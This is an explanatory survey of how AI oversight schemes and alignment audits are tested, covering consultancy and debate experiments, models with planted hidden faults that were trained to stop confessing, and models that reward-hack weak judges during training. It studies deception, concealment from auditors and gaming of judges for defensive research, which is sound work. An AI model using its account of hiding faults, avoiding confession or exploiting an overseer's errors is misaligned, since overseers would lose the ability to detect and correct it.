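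Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who scored too well without the model. One scored 84% on the exam questions, while the others averaged 57%, and the other scored 89% on the stories, while the others averaged 49%. Sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding strong participants makes it harder to observe cases where the model doesn't help.

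| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the model's own best score by about ten points on both tasks. Bowman and colleagues found this encouraging but did not consider the method good enough for high-stakes use. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer wouldn't, and they sometimes accepted confident false claims. When the four participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

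A human-AI team can outscore both of its members even if the human never checks the AI's recommendations. Suppose the programmer knows the right fix for 40% of the bugs and guesses right on half of the rest, so she scores 70% alone. The model is right about 75% of the bugs. If she uses her own answer when she knows it and otherwise follows the model, she scores 40% + 60% × 75% = 85%, which is 15 points better than she did alone and 10 points better than the model.

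If the human knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right on a share *m* of the questions, selective deference scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*, which exceeds the model's own score by *k*(1 − *m*). The gain shrinks as the model improves and as the work gets harder for the human. If she knows only 5% of the answers and the model is right on 95%, the team scores 95.25%, a gain of 0.25 percentage points. The strategy therefore helps very little in the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

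This calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't. If the model already gets right all of the 40% she knows, the team scores 75%, no better than the model alone. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports a similar effect in weak-to-strong supervision, where the gain depends largely on whether the weak supervisor and the strong model know different things. A high score on performance gap recovered may therefore come partly from pooled knowledge.

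The formula comes close to Bowman and colleagues' result on the exam questions. People who scored 57.2% alone on four-option questions would have known about 43% of the answers if they guessed on the others. Following the model's direct answers on the rest would give them 75.6%, and they actually scored 75.4%. On the stories, the same calculation gives 72% with the model's direct answers and 77% with its best prompting method, and the actual score was 77%. This estimate is rough, since people also have hunches and are sometimes sure of wrong answers. Although it can't establish what participants did, it shows that they could have reached these scores without catching a single error.

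*Confirmation bias* looks for signs of deference in the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. The difference was larger in a replication with a stronger model, at 3.6 messages against 5.8. *Confirmation bias* concludes that selective deference probably contributed to the original result. However, careful checking might also produce this pattern, because hard questions lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

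The stories showed no such pattern. *Confirmation bias* suggests that selective deference helped little there, because people could not finish the story in five minutes. In their notes, participants also described checking the model by asking it for a quotation and then finding it in the text.

An evaluator can calculate the selective-deference baseline without running another experimental group. She asks reviewers for an answer and a confidence level before they see any AI output, then replaces their low-confidence answers with the model's. She should set the confidence threshold in advance, since choosing it afterwards would make the baseline unfairly strong.

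### Two attempts to beat open consultancy

*Confirmation bias* also describes two new experiments, designed so that participants would know few of the answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Each question had two options, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both options. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% that participants would have scored by always accepting the model's answer. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant benefit in the planned tests. In an unplanned analysis, people who had read both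 arguments were more accurate on the questions where the model's own answer was wrong.

The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had originally got the question wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught it in a contradiction, combined information from several questions, or both. Looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that lies consistently.

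In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers in Britain read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation about crying at a funeral, for example, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of "klaku".

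The research questions didn't help. Participants who had them averaged 73%, and the others averaged 74% (p = 0.19). The spread of scores implies a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +1 points for the effect on these 48 questions, so a substantial benefit is unlikely. The first 67 participants did slightly worse with the research questions. The other 39, who had revised instructions and earned a bonus for correct answers, showed no significant difference. Poor research questions may explain this result. For the items that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

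Ten other people answered the questions using only web searches and also averaged 73%, so the model alone, people with the web, and people with both scored within about two points of one another. The web-only group was small and not randomly assigned, but two of its members outscored all 106 participants in the main experiment. Even ordinary open consultancy with 20 minutes of research did no better than deferring to the model.

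#### Growing confidence in wrong answers

Participants became more confident in the model's answer after reading it, and again after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. Many said they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it. *Confirmation bias* interprets this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

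Finding no contradiction is some evidence that the model is right. Suppose a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, through misunderstandings, for 5% of right ones. Someone who starts 75% confident that the model is right should be 80% confident after finding nothing and 33% confident after finding a contradiction. Across all the wrong answers, their average confidence should fall to about 66%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding nothing. Misleading sources could also have contributed, since all the wrong answers came from twelve questions.

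The same problem could arise without consultancy. If a company asks its staff to check whether a model is telling the truth about its behaviour, the staff already know what the model would claim, and they may have reasons to believe it. *Confirmation bias* calls this "implicit consultancy" and recommends testing schemes on judges who have already seen the model's answer.

The null results apply only to two simple interventions, two-option questions and non-expert judges, and *Confirmation bias* says they reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. The confirmation bias might also be weaker with a better scheme or easier questions. The version published in March 2026 adds that its authors knew of no public test in which a scheme had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. Elasky and colleagues have since beaten open consultancy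 in three of their five pairings, but with AI judges.

### Measuring the incentive to be truthful

Accuracy under consultancy depends on how often the model argues for the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this problem, the agent score difference (ASD). The experimenter runs the scheme twice on each question, telling the model to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Call the judge's final probability for the true answer in the first run *p*(true), and her final probability for the false answer in the second run *p*(false). Then

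ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than one because they come from separate runs, and a gullible judge may believe both models.

Suppose a developer trains the model with a reward equal to the logarithm of the judge's belief in its answer. The ASD is then the extra reward for arguing for the truth. If the ASD is zero, the model gets the same reward for lying, and if it is negative, the model gets more for lying. The judge's accuracy also depends on which answer the model chooses to defend, so a judge can be accurate just because the model is currently honest.

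Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the difference with a scheme they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on some school maths problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore be over 90% accurate with no oversight, but its ASD is log 1 − log 1 = 0.

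The two measures can also rank realistic reviewers in opposite orders. Suppose lenient reviewers approve 95% of sound changes and 90% of faulty ones, while strict reviewers approve 85% and 30%. If 98% of changes are sound, the lenient reviewers are right 93% of the time and the strict ones 85%. Using approval rates as the probabilities, the ASD is 0.05 for the lenient reviewers and 1.04 for the strict ones. A company that only wants to avoid wrong verdicts, and minds both kinds of error equally, might prefer the lenient reviewers. But if it trains the coding model on their approvals, a faulty change will be almost as likely to be rewarded as a sound one.

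Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues ran a small trial with 100 school maths problems, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as debaters and consultants. They calculated the ASD from squared errors instead of logarithms, which gives a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. The judge alone scored 1.24, so debate scored much higher than consultancy but only slightly higher than no help. For the judge alone, the score measures how much a model would gain by giving the true answer if the judge rewarded whichever answer it already favoured.

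A single argument that the judge couldn't question scored 1.23, far above consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that interaction made the judge easier to manipulate, but some of the gap may come from the wording of the prompts. The consultant was told that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct and that its sole goal was to convince the judge. The debaters and the models giving a single argument shared a different prompt.

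The ASD also relies on a model lying about as well when instructed to as it would for its own reasons. And because the trial averaged over questions, a few lies that succeed completely could go unnoticed. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the worst cases, since a single piece of vulnerable code might cause a disaster.

### Figures to report separately

The same overall accuracy can describe very different schemes. Suppose the coding model submits 1,000 changes, of which 900 are sound.

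| Scheme | Sound changes approved | Faulty changes rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Scheme A | 890 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 90% |
| Scheme B | 840 of 900 | 60 of 100 | 90% |

The company should report accuracy separately for cases where the model is wrong and cases where it is right, just as it would report a detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate separately. If the model is right 95% of the time, a test with 400 changes contains only 20 faulty ones, and a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. To reduce that margin, the company can include more faulty changes in the test, then estimate overall accuracy by weighting the two accuracies by how common each case is in real use.

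Accuracy among overseers who started with the wrong answer also matters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, 2025) reports that debate improved accuracy on COVID-19 claims by up to 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs, but by 4.7 points among sceptical judges who had initially misjudged claims. An average across all judges would hide the smaller gain among those who most needed correcting.

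To get this figure, the company has to ask reviewers for an answer before they see any AI output. It should then separate the results by whether the model was right. When a reviewer is wrong at first and the model is right, she can correct her answer just by deferring to the model. When she is right and the model is wrong, the scheme only has to stop her from changing her mind. If both favour the same wrong fix, pooling their knowledge can't help, and agreement with the model may make her more confident in her mistake.

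Finally, the company should report results by difficulty. *Confirmation bias* notes that in the debate games of Engels and colleagues, more capable judges won more often on questions of constant difficulty, but they may have known more of the answers rather than been better at evaluating arguments. The company could have a separate group of reviewers attempt every bug without help, and sort the bugs by how often that group finds the right fix. Where unaided reviewers do no better than chance, they have little knowledge to add to the model's. If the scheme still beats the model on those bugs, it is probably helping reviewers find the model's errors.

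## Testing audits on models with planted faults

Debate and consultancy help an overseer judge one answer at a time, while an alignment audit covers the whole model, including how it might respond to requests nobody has sent yet.

Suppose the programmer's company tests an outside auditor on a model organism, in this case a copy of its coding model that the company has altered to weaken password checks for one customer. The result depends on both the auditor's skill and how the company planted the fault.

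### Ways to plant a fault

The most direct way to plant the fault is to train on transcripts, which researchers call transcript distillation. The company has another model write several thousand conversations in which the assistant weakens a password check whenever the customer's name comes up, then trains the copy to produce the same replies.

Training on synthetic documents is less direct. The company generates thousands of invented articles, memos and test reports stating that this model weakens password checks for this customer. The copy learns to predict their text and then tends to behave as they describe.

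Researchers usually apply both methods to a finished model, and much or all of the extra training concerns the fault. An accidental fault would more likely develop while the model was also learning about thousands of other subjects. To imitate this, researchers can alter a small part of the data used in the model's original post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is expensive and requires access to the original data.

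### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only praise. One set of models was trained on 6,000 transcripts per behaviour, half of them ordinary conversations, and the other on 40,000 documents per behaviour describing evaluations of a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

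Many of these models confessed to the behaviour when questioned. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained ones on 51%. Such confessions would make the audit too easy, so they trained the models further to stop confessing. One method used rewritten conversations in which the model reveals nothing. A stronger method, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and reduced the two rates to about 1% and 2%. They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways and suppressed confessions in two ways, which produced 56 models.

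The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the model under investigation in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also has an extra tool. It then submits ten guesses, and it succeeds if another model judges that at least one of them describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model in every configuration. The table shows some of the results.

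| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | A helper model writes many openings, and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The audited model writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The audited model continues replies whose first words the helper has chosen | 51.6% |
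| Petri transcripts | The agent reads the results of another automated auditor's tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | A vector added to the audited model's activations is meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Text completion's 58.0% average combines very different results for the planting methods. It scored 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies an average of only about 31% on the transcript-trained ones. The tool has a model continue plain text, and the document-trained models had just learned to write documents about their own faults. Its high scores on those models may therefore come largely from recovering pieces of the training data.

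On the models that combined transcripts with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three to four points on KTO models.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training data's format. The documents far outnumbered the transcripts, and all 40,000 of them described the fault, whereas half of the transcripts were ordinary conversations. Any of these differences could have made the document-trained models easier to audit.

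Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. An auditor who had the list of 14 behaviours and named ten of them without examining the model would succeed 71% of the time, more often than the agent did with any of the 12 tools. The agent didn't have the list, but an auditor might well guess that any chatbot flatters users. To measure the effect of guessing, an evaluator could run the same agent on an unmodified Llama model and count how often its ten guesses include each behaviour.

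### Good evidence that the agent doesn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by asking a judge who knew the planted behaviour whether the tool's output would identify it. Several tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, partly because a judge who knows the answer can recognise a clue that means little to the agent. For example, one planted behaviour was to write code that handles only the known test cases and present it as a complete solution. A tool correctly reported that the model's activations concerned the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded by asking generic questions about code.

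Agents also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the basic text completion tool, the agent never used it. The scaffolded version did better because the helper model automatically generated a wide range of openings.

Other tools distracted the agent. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat. Half of the agents with summaries spent those questions on suspicions taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were mostly irrelevant to the planted behaviours.

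Petri's low average is still a poor reason to discard it. With its transcripts, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it could only chat. On models that withhold information to protect animals, it did worse with the transcripts, succeeding in 37 runs compared with 60 when it could only chat. A company that can run two audits might find more faults by using Petri in only one of them than by running the better audit twice.

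Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way a tool presents its results may matter less as agents become more capable. The company should therefore test a tool with the auditor that will use it, and repeat the test when that auditor changes.

### Traces of narrow training

Document-trained models may also be easy to audit because training on one subject affects how a model processes text about everything else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they took the activations *h* from a middle layer, subtracted the original model's from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the result over all the passages:

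δ = average of (*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original)).

The passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but δ still revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words most closely associated with δ included "culinary". Minder and colleagues also added a scaled-up δ to a model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. A model trained on risky financial advice then responded to a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

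This method was tested on 33 model organisms. An agent based on GPT-5 that could see the method's results and send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat, but could send 50 prompts, did so for 39%. This was a low bar, since for many organisms the agents only had to name the core topic. The first agent gave a mostly complete description for only 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

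Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model has learned something that helps on its training data but not elsewhere. For example, if all the training documents are about baking, a model can predict them slightly better by always giving text about baking a higher probability. To test for overfitting, they removed the trace and measured how well the model still predicted text. Removing the trace reverses the change along δ and keeps the rest of the fine-tuned model's activation. If an activation consists of two numbers and δ affects only the first, an original activation of (1, 4) and a fine-tuned activation of (6, 5) give a replacement of (1, 5).

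Without the trace, all three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them got better at predicting ordinary text, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions made it worse by a similar amount, so its result isn't evidence for or against that explanation.

Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left few or no such traces. An audit tool could therefore score well on model organisms by detecting a trace that a naturally arising fault wouldn't leave.

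The traces mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the documents. Adding one part web text to ten parts document text already had a large effect, and with equal parts no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. But mixing also made the models less likely to adopt the false facts. In the small Llama model, the smallest amount of web text removed the trace almost completely but noticeably weakened the planted beliefs. A weaker fault is presumably harder to find no matter how it was planted, so weaker faults may partly explain the lower scores.

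### The same fault at the same strength

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026, *The Model Organism Lottery*) made model organisms that showed a fault about equally often, to separate the effect of the planting method from the strength of the fault. They used two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three harmless quirks: the false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions.

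Szablewski and colleagues planted each quirk in seven ways. One, the integrated version, altered the preference data (pairs of answers with one marked as better) in OLMo's original post-training. The other six trained a finished model on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The researchers adjusted the training until nearly every version showed its quirk at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's rate. On unrelated prompts, the quirk appeared in no more than 1% of responses. Including repeat runs and variations, they trained 61 models.

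Even so, some versions of a quirk were usually much easier to audit than others. This was true with all the tools, including an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A training method that hid one quirk well could leave another easy to find. The most consistent result was that the integrated versions were often among the hardest to audit. Training the baking models on the same data in a different order made little difference, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the variation, though Szablewski and colleagues checked this for only one quirk.

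Some of the submarine models were trained on examples adapted from existing datasets, and others on examples written by a language model. Both groups mentioned submarines about equally often, but the quirk was generally harder to find in the models trained on the language model's examples.

Szablewski and colleagues also tried distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. They used each organism as the teacher for a clean model of the other type. The 96 students showed the quirks about as often as their teachers, but the activation oracle's accuracy dropped from 41.1% on the original organisms to 16.3% on the students. Accuracy was only 5.6% for students whose teachers had trained on preference pairs. It may have dropped because the students learned the quirk from answers in the teacher's normal style and were never trained on the unusual text used to plant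 it.

So if the company had built only one organism, its auditor might have looked excellent or useless depending on the planting method. The models in this study are very small and the quirks harmless, so the effects may be larger or smaller elsewhere. AuditBench also found large differences between planting methods, using a much larger model and more worrying behaviours, but it did not match how often each version showed the behaviour.

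The tools also usually worked better when they could compare an organism with the model it came from. If a fault arose during the company's own training, there may be no fault-free version to compare against. A tool that depends on this comparison could do well in the test but be unusable in a real audit.

#### Whether unrelated data hides a fault

Szablewski and colleagues disagree with Minder and colleagues about mixing in unrelated data. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle on OLMo models, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, made it substantially easier to find in two, and had little effect in the other four. They used equal parts quirk-related and unrelated data, a much larger share of unrelated data than Minder and colleagues had needed.

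Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Minder and colleagues tested mixing only on synthetic documents, which account for two of the eight comparisons. They also allowed the fault to weaken. Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of the fault in mixed and unmixed versions, and any extra training this required may have restored some of the traces. They later found that one of their sources of unrelated data contained many duplicates, which might have made it less effective.

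Until someone tests these explanations, an evaluator shouldn't assume that mixing in unrelated data makes an organism hard to audit. The method is still easy to try, and the evaluator can check the result by measuring both the traces and the strength of the fault.

### Organisms that leak, degrade or forget

A model organism can also reveal its planted fault when responding to unrelated prompts. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note, examined 18,584 completions from smaller, document-trained AuditBench models based on Qwen. Of these, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer, although the instructions mentioned neither. In a sample of 300 such completions, 41% of the mentions were entirely unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour. At these rates, an auditor who read 100 completions would expect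 about three to reveal the fault in a mention unrelated to the prompt.

In a comment under Arcadia Alignment's note, another team described a tool that exploits such leaks. It has the organism continue thousands of short snippets of ordinary text, then shows the auditor the continuations that are much more likely under the organism than under a reference model. With this tool, the auditing agent's average on AuditBench rose to 73%, higher than with any tool in the original study. The tool could help detect faults introduced through narrow training, but it found no sign of the main fault in models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform deliberately. In one of those models, it instead found a harmless habit of using double negatives.

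The evidence that organisms lose general ability is weaker. Arcadia Alignment found that most organisms did well on a standard knowledge test but followed instructions less reliably and had less consistent preferences than the original models. One Qwen model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. One of AuditBench's creators replied that they had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning and had based their main results on the Llama models. Another commenter pointed out that a model trained to be poetic or flattering would be expected to follow some instructions less precisely. Still, real damage could make an organism easy to identify as abnormal, and an auditor might get credit for noticing the damage instead of the planted fault.

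Some audits retrain the model to make it more honest, and this can erase the fault. Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey coded instructions hidden in a user's message and to deny doing so. It obeyed in 143 of 176 tests and confessed in one. After honesty training, it obeyed in only 14 of the tests but confessed in 103, so at least 89 of the confessions were to something it hadn't done. Training on 500 ordinary examples of following instructions reduced the hidden behaviour by about as much, so the reduction wasn't specific to honesty training.

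### Building a test set of organisms

A company that wants to test an auditor can avoid many of these problems by building several models with planted faults and deciding in advance how to use them.

1. Plant each fault in several ways. With six faults and three planting methods, the company would have 18 organisms. At least one method should avoid training directly on text about the fault, for example by using distillation from a preference-trained teacher. If the company can repeat its own post-training, it should also make a few integrated organisms.

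2. Match the strength of each fault across its versions. The company should measure how often an organism shows its fault when it should and when it shouldn't, then adjust the training and measure again on new prompts. If one version weakens 90% of the relevant password checks and another 30%, the auditor's results can't show which planting method hides the fault better. Szablewski and colleagues also suggest making each organism at several strengths, which would show how much strength itself matters.

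3. Look for side effects. A standard set of tasks can show whether an organism has lost general ability. Reading a few hundred responses to unrelated prompts should reveal frequent leaks. The company should either repair a leaking organism or report its results separately.

4. Include clean models. Some should be unmodified copies. Others should have gone through the same kind of training on something harmless, such as a preference for a certain code layout, because otherwise an auditor could succeed just by noticing that someone had retrained the model. The auditor shouldn't know how many models are clean. If it finds faults in 75% of the organisms but also reports serious faults in half of the clean models, the second figure needs to appear beside the first.

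5. Develop tools on separate faults. The company could use two faults to improve its tools and keep the other four for the final test. Separating only the models would be a weaker precaution, since a tool tuned to find the password fault in one model may find it more easily in the next. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing tools, but the published totals seem to include them. They report 64 runs for some of the development behaviours, which is 16 runs on all four versions. All 12 models had the weaker training against confession, so the tools' poorer results on KTO models may partly reflect what their designers practised on.

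6. Test the fault again after the audit if the auditor has retrained the model. A confession only counts as a success if the organism still has the fault it is confessing to.

7. Treat each organism, rather than each run, as one piece of evidence. Suppose the auditor investigates 12 organisms 16 times each, and always succeeds on six and always fails on the others. Its average is 50%. Treating the 192 runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, but treating the 12 organisms as independent gives about 28. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several organisms share a fault. The company should also report the average for each planting method, since a single average would depend on how many organisms of each kind it happened to build.

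These precautions don't show that a model organism has the kind of hidden intention that worries people most. If the claim is about strategic deception, the company still has the labelling problem that Smith and colleagues described.

### Auditing as a measurable science

Models with planted faults take a lot of work to build. In an early test of auditing, four teams investigated a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three of them found it. Building the model took an estimated 8 to 12 person-months, though by a rough guess a second would take 1.5 to 3. The teams also couldn't repeat the test once they knew the answer. An automated agent can start afresh each time, so AuditBench could compare 13 configurations on the same models.

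Marks (2025), who also co-wrote AuditBench, had already argued for this approach in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*. He proposes that auditing researchers build tools that improve auditing agents' performance on a standard set of tests. Researchers in other areas of machine learning know what they are trying to improve and can tell whether they have improved it, but he thinks alignment researchers often can't.

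Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in a comment under Marks's post. He argued that great science comes from new models and concepts, which people can't compare numerically with the old ones. Marks agreed that a bad metric is worse than none, but replied that the particular metric he was proposing could be good if researchers developed it properly.

Ngo's objection is hard to dismiss, because a standard set of organisms would favor whatever tools find faults in those organisms. For example, a researcher who only wanted to raise the 73% score would keep looking for leaks, while research into how models represent their goals might not raise it for years.

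But researchers found many of these problems by measuring organisms. AuditBench's varied training methods exposed the weakness of its best tool, and the matched organisms made by Szablewski and colleagues showed that differences in strength don't fully explain differences in detectability. Without planted faults, an auditor's failure would usually go unnoticed, because nobody would know there was a fault to find.

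The results are most useful for comparing tools on the same models and for identifying tools that fail. If a tool can't find a planted fault that leaves conspicuous traces, there is little reason to expect it to find a subtler one, provided that the auditor used it competently. The results are also more directly relevant to faults introduced by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of documents, whether by a customer or secretly by an attacker, because this may produce something very similar to the test models.

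Detection rates are much weaker evidence about faults that arise during a developer's own training than about planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which kind of model organism best represents the difficulty of auditing future models. Redwood Research raised a similar concern about a risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, arguing that the auditing games cited in the report are not clearly representative.

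Suppose the company believes there is a 5% chance that its coding model has a serious hidden fault. Its auditor catches 80% of planted faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean models. If the auditor is equally good at catching natural faults, a clean report lowers the probability of a fault to about 1%. If it catches only 20% of natural faults, the probability is still about 4.5%, so the company has learned very little. Testing on more models with planted faults would make the 80% estimate more precise, but the company would still have to estimate the catch rate for natural faults some other way.

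## Testing a scheme while a model is trained against it

An auditor examines a model after training. Developers can also use an oversight scheme during training, by rewarding the model according to the overseer's verdicts. Even a reviewer who judges a fixed set of changes accurately may then fail, because training also rewards the model for the faults she misses.

Selection alone has the same effect, even without training. Suppose the coding model writes *n* versions of each change, a second model scores them out of 100, and the company keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that 60% of versions are sound and score 80, and 38% are faulty and score 20. The other 2% have faults that lead the scoring model to give them 100. If the scoring model accepts anything above 50, it classifies 98% of a random sample correctly.

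The company keeps a sound version if none of the *n* versions is misleading and at least one is sound. The probability of this is 0.98ⁿ − 0.38ⁿ.

| Versions written | Average score of the version kept | Share of kept versions that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 60% |
| 4 | 80 | 90% |
| 10 | 84 | 82% |
| 30 | 89 | 55% |
| 100 | 97 | 13% |

The scoring model is the same in every row. With four versions to choose from, it usually picks a sound one. With 100, there is an 87% chance that at least one is misleading, and a misleading version always outscores the sound ones. Someone who saw only the scores would think the code kept getting better.

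*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by Arcadia Alignment, reports a similar pattern in real models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to programming problems and a weaker model judged them. As the number of solutions to choose from rose from 1 to 20, the judge became more confident in the chosen solution, but that solution was correct less often. On a set of visual puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the effect depends on which errors the judge makes. Training can do more damage than selection, because a model that gets the judge to accept a wrong answer on one question may learn to do so on others. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selection can't reproduce this.

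### Plotting the overseer's score against the true score

To test a scheme under training, the experimenter trains a model using the overseer's verdicts as the reward and sets aside some questions whose answers she never uses in training. She saves the model at regular intervals, has each saved version answer those questions, and plots the overseer's average score and the share of correct answers over the course of training. If the overseer's score keeps rising while the share of correct answers levels off or falls, the model is probably reward hacking, which means earning reward from the overseer's errors instead of doing the task better.

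Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran this test on two small Qwen models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) that solved GSM8K problems. The judges were other language models, which saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. The judge accepted more answers after training than before in all 11 pairings of model and judge where Wang recorded its acceptance rate. The model's average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. The table shows some of the results for the smaller model.

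| Judge | AUROC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | New problems solved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |

On a fixed set of answers, the 3B judge rejected nearly three quarters of the wrong ones, but late in training it rejected only about one in seven. A fixed test still has some value, since judges with a higher AUROC at the start usually deteriorated less (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But it gives little indication of how many wrong answers a judge will eventually accept.

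Accuracy can stay flat during training because the overseer is at fault, or because the training was too short or badly tuned to teach anything. To tell which, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model improved by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved under them. The smaller model improved by only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its flat results may therefore not be evidence about the judges, though its collapse to 2% under the weakest judge clearly is.

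How the experimenter measures accuracy also matters. During training, a model picks each word partly at random, and the accuracy of these training answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. In one pairing, Wang tested the partly trained model on new problems in two ways. With random sampling, its accuracy was 23 points higher than before training. When it always chose the most likely next word, the gain was only 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. Training had mostly made the model's random answers more like its best guess.

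### What to vary, and how an early stop hides the failure

A test's result can depend on how long training runs. Wang tracked the share of wrong answers that a judge would originally have rejected but now accepted. This share passed 30% after an average of 13 to 49 training steps, depending on the pairing of model and judge, so a test that stopped after ten steps would have passed every judge. With the smaller model and the 7B judge, three of the four runs ended after 150 to 250 steps without the share reaching 50%. If the two curves haven't diverged by the end of a test, the experimenter can claim only that the scheme lasted that long.

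Training steps are a crude measure of how much a model has changed, because one recipe can change it more in ten steps than another does in a hundred. Reporting the KL divergence as well helps, because it measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started.

An experimenter can also hide the failure by using the answer key to choose when to stop. In the selection example, a company that wrote four versions of each change would get sound code 90% of the time and might call the scheme a success. But the score keeps rising long after four versions, so in real use, without the answers, the company would have no reason to stop there. The experimenter should report accuracy at the end of a long run as well as at its peak.

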